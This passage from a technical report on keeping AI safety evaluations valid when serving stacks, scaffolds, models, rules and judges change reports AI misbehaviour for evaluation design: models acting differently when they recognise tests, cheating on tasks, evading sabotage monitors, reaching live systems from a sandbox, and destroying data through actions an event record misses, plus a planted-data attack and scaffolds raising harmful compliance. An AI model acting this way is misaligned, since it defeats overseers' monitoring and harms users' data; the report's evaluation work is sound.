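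The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token, because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

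Anthropic did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change and switched to an exact method.

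Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups failed to reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final results looked good. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

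Averaging over all servers can hide such a fault. Suppose the deletion rule's violation rate is 5% on healthy servers and 10% on the wrong ones. Even in the worst hour, the overall rate would be only 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 10% = 5.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, an evaluator would need about 12,500 runs before the fault and another 12,500 during it, by the sample-size formula for separate runs. Testing the two kinds of server separately would take about 430 runs on each for the same chance of detection.

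### An order of work for serving changes

Before changing the hardware or serving software, the evaluator should measure the noise floor by starting the current set-up at least three times, running the same scenarios on each instance and noting the largest difference in results between any two. Without the noise floor, the evaluator cannot interpret any later difference.

The evaluator should next test the exact configuration that users will get, including its precision, batch settings, kernels, chat template and route. If several things are changing at once, Kadadekar recommends checking quantization before batching because quantization has much larger effects. The evaluator should also compare the quantized model with the original in the same engine, because a change of engine may partly cancel or add to the effect of quantization.

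Rare changes require many prompts. If batching genuinely changes a refusal in 0.16% of cases, the chance of seeing at least one change in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9984 ≈ 1,870 prompts.

Running each prompt under both configurations takes about 3,740 requests. This is enough to discover that changes occur, but not to measure how often. The expected number of changes is three, and finding exactly three would give a 95% interval for the rate of about 0.03% to 0.47%. A person should read every apparent change, since nearly three-quarters of those in Kadadekar's review were scoring errors.

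Borderline prompts reveal changes sooner. Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model was less than 70% confident on 16% of questions, and these accounted for at least 86% of the changes caused by each form of quantization. Kadadekar repeated the first experiment on prompts chosen for their sensitivity, and the uncorrected rate of safety changes rose from 0.51% to 1.68%. Such a set needs about a third as many prompts to reveal a change, but its rate does not apply to ordinary use.

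Tests run before release cannot detect a routing fault that begins three weeks later. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An evaluator could do the same with the deletion test by sending a fixed set of scenarios through the live service every day, using test accounts that contain no real data. The scenarios should reach every hardware platform and server type, and the evaluator should report the results for each separately.

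Finally, the evaluator should store the configuration with each result. What to record depends on how much of the stack the evaluator controls, as Pape and colleagues suggest:

- **Own servers:** the engine and its version, the model file and precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, the chat template and any optimisations. Blagojevich and Sunderland would add the kernel that actually ran.
- **A hosted service:** the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, all request settings and any version information that the service returns.
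- **A router that chooses between providers:** all of the details for a hosted service, plus the provider that handled each request and whether the router retried or switched.

A handwritten list of software packages will miss some. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that 48 open-source projects commonly used in AI systems depend on 11,508 software packages. Saving a container image, which holds a copy of all the installed software, is more reliable. With a router, the evaluator can fix the provider for a whole run and turn off automatic switching, as Smyth and colleagues did. They also checked the recorded provider for all 200 runs that used the router. If an evaluator can fix neither the provider nor the model version, Pape and colleagues recommend saying that the result depends on when the test took place.

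## Changing the model or the scaffold around it

An evaluator who changes the harness or the serving stack still wants to measure the same agent, so any shift in the violation rate is unwelcome. A new model or scaffold makes a different agent, so the evaluator should expect a correct monitor to return different results. For example, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

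The approval rule carries over to the new agent, but the old agent's violation rate does not, so the evaluator cannot check the monitor by seeing whether the rate has stayed the same. The evaluator can still check it with scripted violations and scripted compliant runs, because their correct verdicts do not depend on any model.

Old scenarios can make a new model look better than it is. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests uses prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower than GPT-6 Astra. A deletion test made up of the old agent's failures has the same bias. The new agent might fail as often as the old one on fresh scenarios, so the evaluator should add some that nobody chose for their effect on either agent.

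### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much scaffolds change the results of four safety benchmarks. They test social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Six leading models from February 2026 answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

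- **ReAct:** the model can reason and call simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe with direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance, but map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

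Some question types and models changed much more than the averages. The critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose text contained the answer, but slightly raised it on questions where the correct response was that the answer couldn't be determined. Map-reduce barely changed average sycophancy, but it made some models much more sycophantic and others much less. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion.

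| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with direct prompting and third with map-reduce. One possible reason is that its sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions for about half of the questions, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Answers were more sycophantic when the sub-questions repeated these details. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and does not claim that it is the cause.

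### The missing answer options

To find out why map-reduce lowered the scores, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of those runs, the questions contained recognisable answer options. Only eight of the 423 worker calls contained any options. The workers therefore wrote free-text answers to multiple-choice questions, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to turn those answers into a choice.

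Gringras then reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with the options added to every worker's prompt. The table gives the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
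| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain much, but not all, of the loss for most of the models. The new prompts also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may have helped too.

In a separate experiment, models scored 5 to 20 points higher on open-ended versions of the bias, misconception and sycophancy questions than on the multiple-choice versions. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the gap does not measure format alone. But it suggests that map-reduce causes trouble by mixing the formats, with free answers from the workers and a fixed choice at the end, rather than because open-ended questions are harder in general.

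### A check on what each call receives

A simple check would have exposed the missing options before the main experiment. The adapter records the input to every model call as an event and searches each worker's prompt for the answer options. The specification then needs only two more lines:

```
input options_present: Bool
trigger !options_present "Worker prompt lacks the answer options"
```

The trigger would have fired on almost every multiple-choice question that map-reduce split up, so a handful of runs would have been enough to detect the problem without a judge or statistics. Gringras recommends this kind of check for every audit of a deployed agent.

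The same log shows whether the scaffold did anything. Gringras's ReAct scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and 3,517 of 14,441 runs contained one. In the other three-quarters, ReAct made a single call with a longer prompt, which may be why it had so little effect.

In the deletion test, the missing item might be a restriction. Suppose the user writes "free some disk space, but keep the backups", and the scaffold passes a worker only the instruction to delete large files. The worker deletes `backup.tar`, the monitor correctly reports a violation, and the input check shows that the worker never received the restriction. This violation should count, because a real user of the product would lose the backup in the same way. The answer options, by contrast, exist only in the test, so an evaluator who finds them missing should repair the test before drawing conclusions about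 the agent.

The wording of instructions can affect results even when every call receives the right information. In another experiment, Gringras sent BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in their review instructions. A neutral instruction changed accuracy by less than four points, while an aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2 to 22 points.

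A scaffold can also cause scoring errors by changing the style of the answers. Detecting refusals with keywords instead of a language model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. This is another reason to measure a scorer's error rates separately for each agent.

### Scientific agents and harmful requests

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger effects. They sent 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five scaffolds for scientific research. They tried each request three times. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once.

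| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

The requests contained no jailbreak, and the models' weights did not change. With GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent raised the number of successful requests from 1 to 10 out of 50, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p is at most about 0.01).

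GPT-6 Luna, which appears stable in the table, was less stable against an adaptive attack that rewrites each request in response to the model's answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 2% and 38% to 60%. The researchers ran this attack only once per set-up, so the variation between runs is unknown.

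They could not identify the cause. GPT-5.5 inside STELLA gave in to the adaptive attack on 54% of requests. The rate was 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. An evaluator therefore cannot predict the effect of a scaffold from a list of its parts.

These results seem to conflict with the small average effects of ReAct and the critic, especially as both studies tested GPT-5.2. The difference arises partly because only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 questions were harmful requests. If compliance with those alone rose by 18 points, as it did with ChemToolAgent, the overall score would fall by 18 × 125 / 2,617, or about 0.9 points, which is well within the two-point margin.

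The scaffolds also differed. Gringras used simple ones with no outside tools, while Lee and colleagues used complete research agents with their own instructions, tools and control loops. The method of counting matters less, because GPT-5.2's rate still rose from 1.3% to 15.3% with ChemToolAgent and 16.0% with Biomni when averaged over single attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

The comparison with aircraft is weakest when a model can tell that it is in a test. A drone's motors respond to a command the same way whether or not engineers are testing the drone, but an agent may infer from its instructions and surroundings that it is in a test, and may then act differently. The measured rate can therefore misrepresent behaviour in use even when the specification and the adapter are both correct.

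Suppose an agent breaks the deletion rule in 1% of the runs that it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 30% of test runs, the measured rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%. If its successor behaves the same way in each situation but recognises 80% of test runs, the measured rate falls to 1.8%. Both agents would still break the rule in 5% of runs with users.

Recent models are good at telling test runs from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. The benchmark measures what models can recognise when asked, which is an upper limit on what they notice unprompted.

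*瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found stated suspicion of being tested in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, up from 27.7% for its predecessor. The newsletter Transformer reports Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

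Recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities, according to research that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises. The evidence on how behaviour changes is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.
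- Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a passage of the system card that Ivanov quotes.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap, a difference between observed and unobserved behaviour, of more than 1%.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. All six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

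Hsu and Arnesen also tested a possible explanation. Telling an agent what the evaluation was for made a large difference, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects, but telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. An agent that misidentifies a deletion test as a speed test might therefore delete more freely than it would for a real user. Evaluators cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that every model behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

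Developers also don't always publish how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

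### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. 新智元 describes an evaluation in which DeepSeek's model showed awareness of being tested in 77% to 95% of cases when the safety conflict was obvious, and in 25% to 67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario. Convincing file names will therefore do little to disguise a deletion test if no user would plausibly make the request.

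In that study, removing system prompt instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking also eliminated awareness, even in capable models. A new scaffold that adds such an instruction could increase awareness and change a test result without changing how the agent treats real users.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is stronger evidence than results from a set of invented dilemmas because the tasks are real and therefore plausible, though a model may still notice that a simulated tool behaves oddly.

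The other response is to monitor the agent in real use, where the separation borrowed from aviation is useful. With an adapter for the live product, the evaluator can apply the same approval rule to tests and to customers' runs, so a difference in violation rates cannot come from a difference in the rule. The evaluator still has to compare similar situations, such as runs in which an unapproved file blocks the agent's task, because most real tasks give the agent no reason to delete anything. OpenAI has begun to track this gap between tests and real use, and it monitors all external tool-enabled use of GPT-6 Astra for misalignment.

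Monitoring in use detects a deletion only once the agent has attempted it, and rare situations may take months to appear. A model could also try to evade the monitor. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes do so without alerting the company's internal monitors. An agent cannot evade the approval rule by hiding its reasoning, because the rule depends on actions, but it could evade the rule by acting in a way that the event record leaves out.

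### Actions outside the event record

A more capable agent may do this without intending to evade. 新智元 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which Claude, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the real internet and the live systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude took everything it first encountered to be part of the simulation. An event record that covered only the sandbox would not have shown what happened on those systems.

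New tools create similar gaps in the deletion test. An agent with access to cloud settings could shorten the retention period, so the storage service erases the user's files a week later. An agent that can run scheduled jobs could schedule a deletion for after the run, and one with encryption tools could encrypt the files and discard the key. Each of these actions destroys data without producing a deletion event, so the old record was sufficient only for agents that couldn't take them.

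Some agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, which use GPT-6 Astra, run continuously, so a run has no natural end. The monitor therefore never receives the end-of-run event that would change its verdict from "undecided" to "satisfied", and the evaluator has to divide the record into fixed periods.

The adapter's start-up check of the tool list cannot detect new uses of old tools, so the adapter should also produce an "unclassified" event for every command, state change or outgoing connection that its mapping does not cover. If the old agent produced two of these events in 1,000 runs and the new one produces 40, the evaluator should extend the mapping before relying on the violation rate. Until then, runs with unclassified events should be counted the same way as runs with missing events.

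After extending the record, the evaluator should also run the new adapter on the old agent's raw logs. If those logs don't contain the added information, the old rate covers only the kinds of action in the old record.

### Which changes require new runs

How much to repeat depends on what a change can affect:

| What the change can affect | Examples | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the logs or the adapter | A new log format; a faster adapter | An adapter test with stored logs and scripted violations |
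| The model's answers, but not its weights, instructions, tools or control loop | New hardware; an update to the inference engine or harness | A bridging run on a sample of scenarios, then a full rerun if the difference may exceed the margin |
| The model's weights, or the scaffold's instructions, tools, memory, permissions or control loop | A new model; a reworded system prompt; an added critic | A full rerun |
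| The kinds of action available | Access to cloud settings; scheduled jobs; delegation to other agents | An extended event record, an adapter test, then a full rerun |

The first row applies only if the model receives exactly the same input as before. The evaluator can confirm this by replaying a scripted run in the old and new versions and comparing every prompt character by character. The third row is close to what Lee and colleagues recommend, which is to run new safety tests whenever the base model, system instructions, tools or orchestration change. Gringras's experiment with review instructions is a good reason to include rewording.

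If a product's prompts change each week, a full rerun after every edit may be impractical. The evaluator could instead test a sample after each edit, rerun everything before each major release, and monitor the product in between. A sample of about 45 runs in each set-up has an 80% chance of revealing a rise from 2% to 20%. It would miss most smaller changes, so the evaluator should not describe the edited agent as fully tested. If the product offers several models, each needs its own sample, because the same scaffold can shift their results in opposite directions.

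The rule works only if the evaluator knows what has changed. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The evaluator should compare the model identifier returned with each answer against the one requested. If results on the daily test scenarios shift by more than the noise floor and nobody can explain why, the safest course is to treat the model as new and rerun the whole evaluation.

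## Deciding when the specification itself must change

Rerunning an evaluation does not help if the specification is wrong. Volocopter's engineers froze each specification after log-file analysis, but freezing a specification also preserves any mistakes in it. Evaluators need a way to correct the specification while keeping results comparable with earlier ones and preventing anyone from using a correction to make a failing agent pass.

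### Reasons for a revision

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| A gap | The rule requires permission but doesn't exclude permission that the agent gives itself |
| An ambiguous term | "Restore by ordinary means" might or might not include asking an administrator for a backup |
| A wrong threshold | The limit of 20 destructive actions an hour flags routine clean-ups that users approved |
| A new kind of action | The agent can now delegate work, and the rule doesn't state whether it answers for deletions by another agent |
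| A revised policy | The company decides that approvals expire after 24 hours |

Some apparent gaps in the specification are faults in the adapter. For example, encrypting a user's files and discarding the key already fits the definition of destructive, so the evaluator should extend the adapter's mapping rather than change the rule.

The rule about known payees in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* allowed a payment if the payee had appeared earlier in the account data, but an attacker can sometimes write into that data. One planted line defeated a simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then tied each payee to the lookup that had returned it. The revised rule resisted the planted line, caught as many attacks as before and flagged no more benign runs.

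### When a new agent fails the old rule

Suppose a new agent exceeds the hourly limit in 12% of runs, and its developers propose raising the limit from 20 to 40. These failures alone don't justify the change, because any agent would pass if the limit were high enough. But people also discover bad rules through failures, so the evaluator should still consider the proposal.

The evaluator can ask whether the people responsible for the policy would have accepted these runs from any agent. These people should label a sample that includes runs from older agents, without knowing which agent produced each run. If they consider 30 approved deletions an hour harmless whichever agent makes them, the threshold was wrong. If they object to the same behaviour in the older agents' runs, the rule is sound and the new agent has failed it.

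It also matters whether evaluators change a specification before or after they see the results. Zhang and Yang made 17 amendments to their plan for comparing judges and documented each one before looking at the results it affected. The amendments added tests or widened the scope, but none redefined a main outcome after they had seen it. An evaluator who has already seen the new agent's results can't fully match this, and should publish the agent's violation rate under both the old rule and the new one.

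### From a proposed change to a new version

A revision can follow these steps:

1. The evaluator writes down the reason for the change, with example traces and the verdict each should receive.
2. The evaluator tests the new version on stored traces with known verdicts, then freezes it along with its thresholds and any judge.
3. The new version gets a number, which the evaluator stores with every result. The adapter has its own number.
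4. The person responsible for the written policy approves any change of meaning. The monitor's maintainer can approve a change of wording. Neither should belong to the team whose agent is awaiting release.
5. The evaluator replays stored traces through both versions and investigates every difference.

An edit that changes only a specification's wording, such as renaming a stream or rearranging a formula, leaves every possible verdict the same. Such an edit might take the specification from version 1.0 to 1.1, while a change of meaning would take it to 2.0.

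Replay can reveal an accidental change of meaning but cannot rule one out. For example, replacing ONCE approved(o) with (NOT revoked(o)) SINCE approved(o) changes the specification's meaning but changes no verdict on runs in which nobody revoked an approval. A short artificial trace with a revocation would reveal the change.

Evaluators should treat every edit to a model judge's instructions as a change of meaning. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same stored answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 differently worded prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and varied by up to 20.1 percentage points even among prompts with the same structure and framing. The share for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points, so stable results for one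 model cannot show that an edit leaves other models' results unchanged.

### 10,000 stored runs under two versions

Suppose version 2 of the deletion rule makes two changes. It counts an object as restorable only if the user can restore it without an administrator's help. It also lets the approval of a folder cover the files inside. The evaluator replays 10,000 stored runs, without running the agent again:

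| | Version 2 flags the run | Version 2 does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 flags the run | 190 | 10 |
| Version 1 does not flag it | 70 | 9,730 |

Version 1 flags 200 runs (2.0%) and version 2 flags 260 (2.6%). The agent did the same things in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the specification. The difference is exact for these runs, but as an estimate for future runs of the same agent, it has a standard error of √(80 − 60²/10,000) / 10,000, or about 0.09 percentage points.

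The number of flagged runs rose by only 60, but 80 runs received a different verdict, and a person can read all 80. Each of the 70 new flags should involve an object that only an administrator could restore, and each of the 10 lost flags should involve an approved folder. If three of the new flags involve neither, version 2 contains an unintended change. Replaying the runs with each of the two changes applied separately makes the cause easier to find. The 9,920 runs on which the versions agree still need occasional checks, as with two adapters.

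The evaluator should restate the earlier result as "2.0% under version 1 and 2.6% under version 2, from the same 10,000 runs". If the next agent breaks version 2 in 2.1% of 10,000 new runs, the evaluator can then compare that with 2.6% and see an improvement of about 2.3 standard errors. Comparing it with the old 2.0% would make the new agent look slightly worse.

Each of the other agents' traces has to be evaluated under version 2, because multiplying their old rates by 1.3 would not be valid. An agent that never touches files with administrator-only backups would gain no flags from the first change, and one that often works in approved folders might lose many through the second. If an agent's traces no longer exist, its result remains a version 1 result.

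UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how Inspect can do this kind of rescoring. The command `inspect score` applies a new scorer to a stored log without generating the model's output again. By default, it keeps the old scores beside the new ones and writes the result to a separate file. The added scorer uses its own metrics, not the original evaluation's, so the evaluator should check that both sets of scores use the same denominator.

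Replay applies version 2 to what the agent did under its old instructions. If the developer also puts the revised policy into the agent's instructions, the agent may act differently, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when its instructions explained when to ask for confirmation. The evaluator then needs new runs as well as a replay.

### When the old record lacks a field

Suppose version 3 adds the 24-hour limit on approvals, but the old event record contains only the order of events. The 260 runs that broke version 2 also break version 3, because the new limit can only add violations. Another 1,500 runs contain approved destructive actions and no known violation. The monitor must return "undecided" for these, because the record doesn't show how old the approvals were. The other 8,240 runs contain no destructive action, so they still satisfy the specification.

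The old agent's violation rate under version 3 is therefore between 260 and 1,760 in 10,000, or 2.6% to 17.6%. That range is too wide for most comparisons. The old record fails the sufficiency condition because a run with a one-hour-old approval and a run with a two-day-old approval look identical in it but need different verdicts.

Other information may make up for the missing times. If the harness stopped every run after two hours and approvals never carried over between runs, no approval could have expired, and all 1,500 runs are compliant. The raw logs may also contain times that the old adapter left out. If so, the evaluator can extend the adapter and process the logs again. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rerun the old agent or leave its result under version 2.

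Even a complete record includes only the situations that were tested. If version 3 also covers delegation and none of the old scenarios let the agent delegate, replay will find no delegation violations, regardless of how the agent would have behaved if it could delegate.

### Replacing a model judge

A model judge is part of the specification φ, so changing the judge means giving φ a new version number, even if the judge's instructions stay the same. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much changing the judge matters in practice.

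In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged the safety of the same answers from GPT-4o mini. For requests about violence and other overt harms, their verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha was −0.04. The judges still agreed 74% of the time in these fields, because most of them called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same answers unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice, so switching to it would have turned a good safety score into a very poor one. These are mostly small or old models, but they disagreed about what "safe" means, and a more capable judge would not necessarily settle that.

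Other benchmarks barely moved:

- *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how models handle physical risks, replaced GPT-5 as judge with Claude Sonnet 5 and then Gemini 3.7 Flash. None of the scores for five models changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.
- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) had a second judge grade stored answers from nine models on cybersecurity tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts.
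- *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) compared four judges on 12 models and found largely consistent rankings, with minor shifts in the scores themselves.

One likely explanation is that *EmbodiSafety* left its judges less to decide by giving them reference answers and detailed criteria, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave theirs no reference answers. Consistent rankings are also less reassuring when a developer has to meet a fixed limit, since a small shift in scores can change the decision.

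Differences between judges' results can come from their prompts. In a second experiment by Zhang, GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers harmful on average, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GLM-5 used only four prompts, which had also produced high rates with Sonnet. Sonnet's average for those four prompts was about 17%, so GLM-5 was the more lenient judge when both used the same prompts. Zhang had no human labels, so neither judge's rate is known to be correct.

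A newer judge is not reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families. Only two showed a significant gain in accuracy after correction for multiple tests, both for the step from a very small model to a slightly larger one.

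### A test against human-labelled cases

Before adopting a new judge, the evaluator should run it and the old one on the same labelled runs. Suppose people have labelled 100 violating runs and 100 compliant ones:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violating runs flagged | 90 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Compliant runs flagged | 3 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Total mistakes | 13 | 13 |
| Expected measured rate if 5% of runs are violations | 7.4% | 13.4% |

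Both judges are right in 93.5% of the labelled cases, yet the new one would nearly double the measured violation rate. In ordinary use, compliant runs are far more common than violating ones, so false alarms dominate:

Old judge: 0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 7.4%.

New judge: 0.96 × 5% + 0.09 × 95% = 13.4%.

The evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately rather than overall accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen correction would bring both rates back to 5% if these error rates were exact, but nine false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5% to 16%.

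The labelled runs should come from the agents and situations in the evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that did well on standard test sets did much worse on jailbroken answers from various models, often little better than chance. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than a typical mixture, but those cases determine an attack's reported success rate. Fiedler recommends reporting how much a judge's reliability differs between the models being compared, with a confidence interval.

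Running the old judge twice shows how often its verdicts change between runs. For judges that give graded scores, Zhang and Yang propose three checks in order, using about 200 calls on labelled cases. If the new judge no longer separates good cases from bad, the evaluator should not use it. If it changes the order of cases more than a second run of the old judge does, the evaluator should rescore the old cases with the new judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibration is enough. One new version of Mistral failed the first check by giving 93% of research proposals the same score, although its written reasons remained specific to each proposal. It still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones, so a judge's success on one kind of material is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

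If the new judge passes, the evaluator should replay the stored traces through both judges and restate the old results, as for any other new version. This has to happen while the old judge is still available, and evaluators may lose access to it. During the essay-scoring study, for example, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'.

The judges' raw answers are worth keeping too. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated before reaching a verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. However, the program counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for option A and did not store the original text, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate without rerunning the experiment.

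A hosted judge can also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method that regularly sends the current judge items from a fixed, human-labelled set. Because the items and labels never change, a lasting shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge, not the product under test. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of trials where nothing had changed. The judges in these trials scored the quality of general answers and summaries, so a safety evaluator would still have to find out how many labelled runs the method needs when violations are rare.

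### Version numbers in Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 evaluations for Inspect, gives every task a version such as 3-D. According to its *Task Versioning*, the number rises when a change could make a model's new results not comparable with its old ones, and the letter changes when users have to call the task differently. Changes to the scoring logic, data or prompts raise the number, as do changes to parameters that influence scoring.

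The listed examples do not include a new judge model. It arguably counts as a parameter, but an explicit rule would be safer. No such rule can catch a provider's silent update, because the task's code stays the same.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an illustration based on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3-A and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4-B. Version 4-B raised a time limit to six minutes, which could explain some or all of the improvement. The guide suggests either running the old model on the new version, as METR did after changing its tasks, or running the new model on the old version.

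Both remedies require new runs, which are unavoidable if the time limit has changed. If only the scoring rule has changed, the evaluator can rescore the stored logs instead, which takes less compute and removes the random variation between runs. The version number does not show which of these changed, so the evaluator has to check the changelog.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also revise the documents from which evaluators derive their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The update clarified the principles for the assistant's relationships with teenagers and its handling of false premises. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", removed guidance for models that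 predate reasoning, and made small wording changes.

OpenAI has said it will regularly publish new versions in a public repository, but will not write a blog post about each one. Outsiders can use the repository to compare versions, and evaluators can use it to state which version a test used.

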